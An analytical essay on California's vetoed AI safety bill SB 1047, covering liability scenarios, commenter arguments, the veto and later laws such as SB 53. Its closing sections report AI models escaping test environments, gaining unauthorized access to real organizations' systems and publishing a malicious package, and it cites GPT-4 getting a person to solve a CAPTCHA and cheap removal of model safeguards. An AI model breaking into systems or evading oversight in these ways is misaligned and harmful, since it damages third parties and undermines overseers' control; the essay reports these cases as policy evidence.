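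Under SB 1047, the state could have asked a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred, and harm did not have to be critical to trigger a penalty. Brookings described these powers too narrowly, reporting that the Attorney General would be able to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. Zvi read the clause more accurately, but thought a court would set a high bar for an early injunction, and called it "rather scary" to reserve the serious fines for after the damage.

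A developer that spent $100 million on computing would have faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, under caps of 10 and 30 percent. One commenter in the veto thread wondered how much Google or Microsoft could expect to pay in fines over ten years. The total could not be calculated from the caps alone, because the Attorney General could also have sought monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees, which the bill did not cap. The bill would also have voided contracts meant to shift a developer's liability onto its users.

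### Three cases

If a covered chatbot had repeated weapon instructions that anyone could find with an ordinary search, the bill's exclusion for public information would have applied. The result would not have been a critical harm, even if a user killed many people with the weapon. The case is harder if the chatbot gathered scattered public facts and corrected the user's mistakes along the way, because that help was not itself public. The bill did not address this, so a court would have had to decide.

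In the second case, someone fine-tunes a copy of a published model and uses it in a cyberattack on a power grid that causes $600 million of damage. This is a critical harm if the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Unless the fine-tuning was large enough to make the attacker a developer, the state would try to hold the company that trained the original model liable. A drafting error left it unclear whether a cheaply fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative, but the Attorney General could argue that the original model itself had materially enabled the attack.

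To hold the company liable, the state would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Much would depend on whether the company had tested how easily others could remove its model's safeguards. Brookings reported that a determined person could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a company that had relied only on its model's refusals would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. If the company lost, the penalty for a first violation involving a $100 million model could not exceed $10 million, one sixtieth of the damage, but damages were uncapped and made up most of the financial threat.

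The last case is a model that contributes to one person's death. If a chatbot gives a patient fatally bad medical advice, that is not a critical harm, and the bill gave the developer no duty to prevent it. But suppose a company skips the required safety tests and releases a model that it should have held back, and someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, killing one patient. That death is not a critical harm either, but the Attorney General could seek the full 10 percent penalty, because the penalty clause required only that a violation had caused "death or bodily harm to another human".

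### What negligence law already covered

Victims in all three cases could have sued without SB 1047. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted. The bill still allowed those lawsuits. Zvi expected it to work largely through them, because a court could compare what a company had promised in its published safety plan with what it did. Ordinary negligence law did not require developers to write and publish such a plan, or to hire an auditor, before something went wrong.

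Legal opinion was divided over how much of the liability was new. Brookings and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* said that developers already had a duty to take reasonable care and that the bill mostly clarified what that duty meant. If so, companies that published weights already faced much of the risk that critics attributed to the bill. The Chamber of Commerce objected as though the bill would shift liability that belonged to malicious users onto developers.

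No AI model had yet caused a catastrophe, so no court had settled the question. In the power grid case, the company could argue under ordinary law that the attacker's crime, not its own carelessness, was the legal cause of the damage. The victims would answer that the company should have foreseen the crime. Zvi thought a careless developer would probably lose. SB 1047 would have weakened the company's argument if the state sued, because the bill expressly required developers to guard against harms that their models enabled other people to cause.

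## The case for the bill, and whether to regulate models or their uses

Few of the comments on the veto defended SB 1047. Of the about 155 comments in the longer of the two runs in the surviving copy, 40 oppose the bill, 16 support it, and 19 only correct a claim about it. The other 80 or so are about other subjects, such as how well California is governed or Wiener's other bills.

These figures come from reading each comment on its own. A comment counts as opposing if it attacks the bill, welcomes the veto or denies the danger, and as supporting if it defends the bill or argues that the danger is real. It counts as a correction if it only disputes a fact about the bill, its backers or the veto. The copy doesn't mark where one comment ends and the next begins, so another reader's figures might each differ by several. It also omits usernames, so the tally counts comments rather than people,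 and one person could have written half of the 16 supporting comments. More than half of the corrections rebutted an opponent of the bill, so opponents met more resistance than the number of supporting comments suggests.

Californians, however, favored the bill by 62 percent to 25 percent in a poll whose neutral wording the AI Policy Institute, a polling group, had agreed on with Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill. Zvi reported the result after the veto but granted that most voters had hardly thought about the subject.

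The defender of the bill who called its veto an own goal for humanity thought other users were downvoting the comment, which is plausible given the tally. This commenter guessed that readers saw the danger as unrelated to present reality, then partly agreed, writing that the bill shouldn't scare anyone releasing a model at GPT-4's level.

### The defenders' argument

Together, the bill's defenders made a four-step argument, though no single commenter set out all of it. Future models may be able to cause mass harm. The largest models will get that ability first. Precautions have to come before release, because nobody can undo a release. So the law should bind the companies that develop the largest models.

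Many opponents rejected the first step. One asked how much a model adds if people could do the same damage without it. The self-described researcher saw no risk beyond "overconfident automation", and thought it could be handled the way existing laws handle loan decisions. Defenders answered that the bill was about later systems. One compared OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, to GPT-1, and asked readers to imagine its equivalent of GPT-4. Another said that anyone predicting AI's abilities three, five or ten years ahead should have "absolutely massive error bars". The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on a forecast. But uncertainty justifies a light precaution more easily than a burdensome one, so the argument still depended on how burdensome the bill was.

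A skeptic also dismissed a well-known test in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. The testers had placed GPT-4 inside a program that let it run code and delegate to copies of itself, so the skeptic argued that the model itself never had the ability. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, still lists the episode among early signs that models can evade human oversight. The skeptic described the setup correctly, but anyone can write such a program, and companies now sell models that work as agents in much the same way.

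One commenter argued that a model's danger depends on what people connect it to. In this view, a model 100 times larger than any in existence would be harmless if its output went nowhere, while a small, bad one could do terrible things in a hospital or a nuclear reactor. A defender of the bill replied that a model can also cause harm through the people who read its output, for example by coaching someone who works in a laboratory.

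They were talking about different harms. A poor hospital model hurts patients because it is unreliable, and a better one would probably hurt fewer, but advice on building weapons gets more dangerous as it gets more reliable. SB 1047 dealt with catastrophes, so the hospital example shows that California needed other laws as well, a point the bill's supporters could accept.

However, size is an imperfect guide even to catastrophic ability. The committee's analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. SB 1047 would not have covered this kind of specialized tool. Developers can also spread abilities to cheaper models through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. The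 link between size and catastrophic ability is therefore most plausible for general-purpose models, and only for a while after a new ability appears.

On precautions before release, one commenter objected that audits "cannot prove anything" and only look backward. Someone replied that an auditor could check whether a company's release process included tests for specific malicious behavior, which would affect every later release. The final bill required something similar, since auditors would have checked whether developers were following the law, not certified that a model was harmless.

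Another commenter found it laughable that a law was needed to make sure computers could be switched off, since electrical codes require disconnects almost everywhere. One reply pointed out that a model running on machines around the world has no single switch. Another suggested that a model dangerous enough to need shutting down would already have copied itself elsewhere. If so, the bill's shutdown clause would have helped little, and testing before release would have mattered more.

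The bill's written safety plans met a stronger objection outside Hacker News, in a comment on *In Support of SB 1047*. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, wrote the post. A reader called Neil replied that companies would copy one another's plans, because their best defense in court would be to have done what everyone else did. If the common plan had a gap, they would all fail in the same way. This is a real drawback of judging care by industry practice, though outsiders would find the gap harder to notice if the plans weren't published.

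The last step assumed that a state could bind these companies. One commenter thought California had no leverage, because the algorithms were mostly public and the chips came from abroad, and expected the bill only to drive research away. But the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, and Aaronson noted that virtually every AI company was either based there or did many things subject to California law. A laboratory that moved its researchers to Texas would still have had the same duties unless it also stopped doing business in California.

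### Nuclear weapons and cryptography

One opponent asked readers to imagine that nuclear weapons were made from large numbers of telephones. A government could restrict telephone sales, but somebody would build the bombs anyway, and ordinary people would have worse telephones. The commenter also said that restrictions on cryptography had never kept unbreakable codes from criminals, and concluded that society should prepare to deal with disasters when they come.

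The telephone comparison fails on cost, because almost anyone can buy a telephone but few companies could spend $100 million on training a single model, and the bill left cheaper models alone. The cryptography comparison has the same problem, since a competent programmer can implement a published cipher in an afternoon. Cryptography is a much better comparison once a company has published a model's weights, which people can copy as easily as any other file, so it supports acting before release.

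One commenter replied that nuclear weapons were probably the best example of a technology limited by international agreement. Another added that sabotage and assassination had helped. Nuclear arms control does not work as a model for SB 1047, because one American state cannot make treaties or inspect foreign laboratories. Nuclear controls also rely on scarce material and large plants. Training a frontier model requires large data centers, but running a stolen or downloaded copy takes far less computing power.

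### The experts and employees who backed the bill

Several commenters cited the authority of the bill's supporters. One quoted the news report that Hinton and Bengio were outspoken supporters and that 119 current and former employees of the biggest AI companies had signed a letter urging the bill's passage. But this commenter wondered why such intelligent people backed a text that sounded impossibly vague, and added that expertise in AI doesn't qualify anyone to give legal advice.

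The signatures are good evidence that informed people took the danger seriously, especially those from OpenAI and Google staff, whose employers opposed the bill. They are weaker evidence that the bill's clauses would have worked. Another commenter posted warnings about AI from famous researchers and executives, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's head. Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, yet his company fought the bill, so people could clearly accept the danger without supporting this remedy.

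SB 1047's most enthusiastic supporter in the thread described it as groundwork for humanity's survival. Defenders who wrote at length elsewhere claimed less for it. Zvi, who fears extinction from AI, wrote that the bill would mainly make companies that spend $100 million on a model publish a safety plan and follow it. Aaronson thought it did "remarkably little". He wrote that it might look like tissue paper in front of a tank to someone expecting a sudden AI takeover. He expected it to help most if the dangers grew gradually, leaving governments time to respond.

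Aaronson also argued that people who think AI is harmless have no reason to fear liability, because liability has serious consequences only when harm occurs. He overlooked the cost of audits and paperwork, which companies would have paid whether or not harm occurred. He was franker about open weights than most supporters, writing that if the law stopped a company from publishing a model that others could easily use to start a pandemic, that was "the intended effect".

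### The veto message and its two readings

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) faulted the bill for regulating models based on their size and cost rather than their actual risks. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might have to act alone.

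One commenter took Newsom's explanation for the veto at face value. They read him as agreeing with the mathematician Terence Tao that government should regulate the people who deploy AI, not those who invent it, and as wanting stricter rules. For example, they argued, AI isn't safe for health care decisions just because its training took fewer than 10^26 operations. Another commenter wrote that Newsom was "dissembling". They thought he had given in to venture capitalists and would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill.

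There is evidence for part of the second reading. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, the investor Ron Conway apparently lobbied against SB 1047. He had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed the bill, to help draft new guardrails. The blog said Andreessen Horowitz was a backer of her startup.

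None of this proves that investors changed his mind. Newsom's own words and actions are better evidence against his stated reason, that the bill covered too little. As Zvi pointed out, Newsom had publicly worried about the bill's "chilling effect" weeks before the veto, which is hard to square with that reason. A year later he signed SB 53, which has much lighter duties but also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so size cannot have been his decisive objection. He may have yielded to donors or believed that the bill would damage an important industry.

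One commenter called the veto "a massive win for tech, startups, and America", but investors did not react as if it were. According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, yet Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by only about 0.5 percent on average the trading day after the veto, roughly the same as the Nasdaq index. This counts against claims that the bill would have wrecked the whole industry. It is weaker evidence about startups and open models, because harm to them might barely affect the value of such large companies.

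### Models or uses

Regulating uses means making rules for the employer, hospital or bank that uses a model. The commenter who accused Newsom of dissembling thought such rules "vastly more intrusive" than SB 1047 and easier for industry to capture. Zvi expected a growing list of things that businesses must ensure their AI does or doesn't do, and thought the rules would also affect small companies and open models. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, shared this fear. He pointed to companies seeking state contracts, which already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

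Zvi also objected that use rules cannot stop a catastrophe, because terrorists and hostile governments ignore them. Astral Codex Ten asked whether the state proposed to regulate al-Qaeda if it fine-tuned a model from Meta. That is a good question, but rules can also apply to businesses between the developer and the attacker. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law requiring gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check what genetic material they ship, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Even with a perfect chatbot, a bioterrorist may still need to buy DNA. Such checks work only where an attack depends on something that a business sells, and many cyberattacks do not.

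### What California passed afterwards

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The table compares SB 53 with the final text of SB 1047, using the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 as amended that September.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
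| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Standard of care | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
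| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million |
| Scale of catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |

SB 1047 and SB 53 both protected whistleblowers and planned the CalCompute cluster. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, then requires the company to follow its own published plan. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The committee's list of late concessions includes the removal of audits due to start in 2030 and a tenfold cut in the maximum penalty.

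California revived outside assessment in a milder form in September 2026. SB 813 sets up independent organizations to assess AI systems, but the scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both measures, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

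Rules on how AI is used multiplied at the same time. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Business groups complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), much as they had about SB 1047. So Zvi was right that use rules were coming, but predictions that the next frontier bill would be harsher were wrong. Ball had the best guess. After the veto, he suggested splitting SB 1047 into audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and California has since passed a version of each.

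### Whether a model could hack on that scale

On the night of the veto, one commenter asked what the risk was, and how a model could possibly hack something and cause $500 million of damage or mass casualties. A defender of the bill asked in reply whether someone who did build a technology capable of that should release it.

Incidents over the next two years provided part of the answer. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According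 to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, one model reached a production database, and another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems. A third scanned about 9,000 targets.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

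These cases show that a model can break into real systems without anyone ordering it to attack them. They also weaken one of the thread's arguments for regulating uses, that connecting a model to something it can harm is "a deliberate act". In Anthropic's four cases, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The UK institute, however, had deliberately switched on internet access. Someone who favors regulating uses could still argue that the fault lay in how people set up the tests.

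No known case, including those involving a database, 15 infected systems and a large scan, came near the bill's threshold of $500 million in damage. SB 1047 applied that threshold both to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, so a break-in outside critical infrastructure could also have counted if it did enough damage. The commenter's doubt about scale has therefore not been refuted, though it now concerns how much damage a model could do rather than whether it could break in.

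SB 53 probably did not require the companies to report these incidents to the state. Under the definitions in the committee's analysis, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without injury, but only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe.
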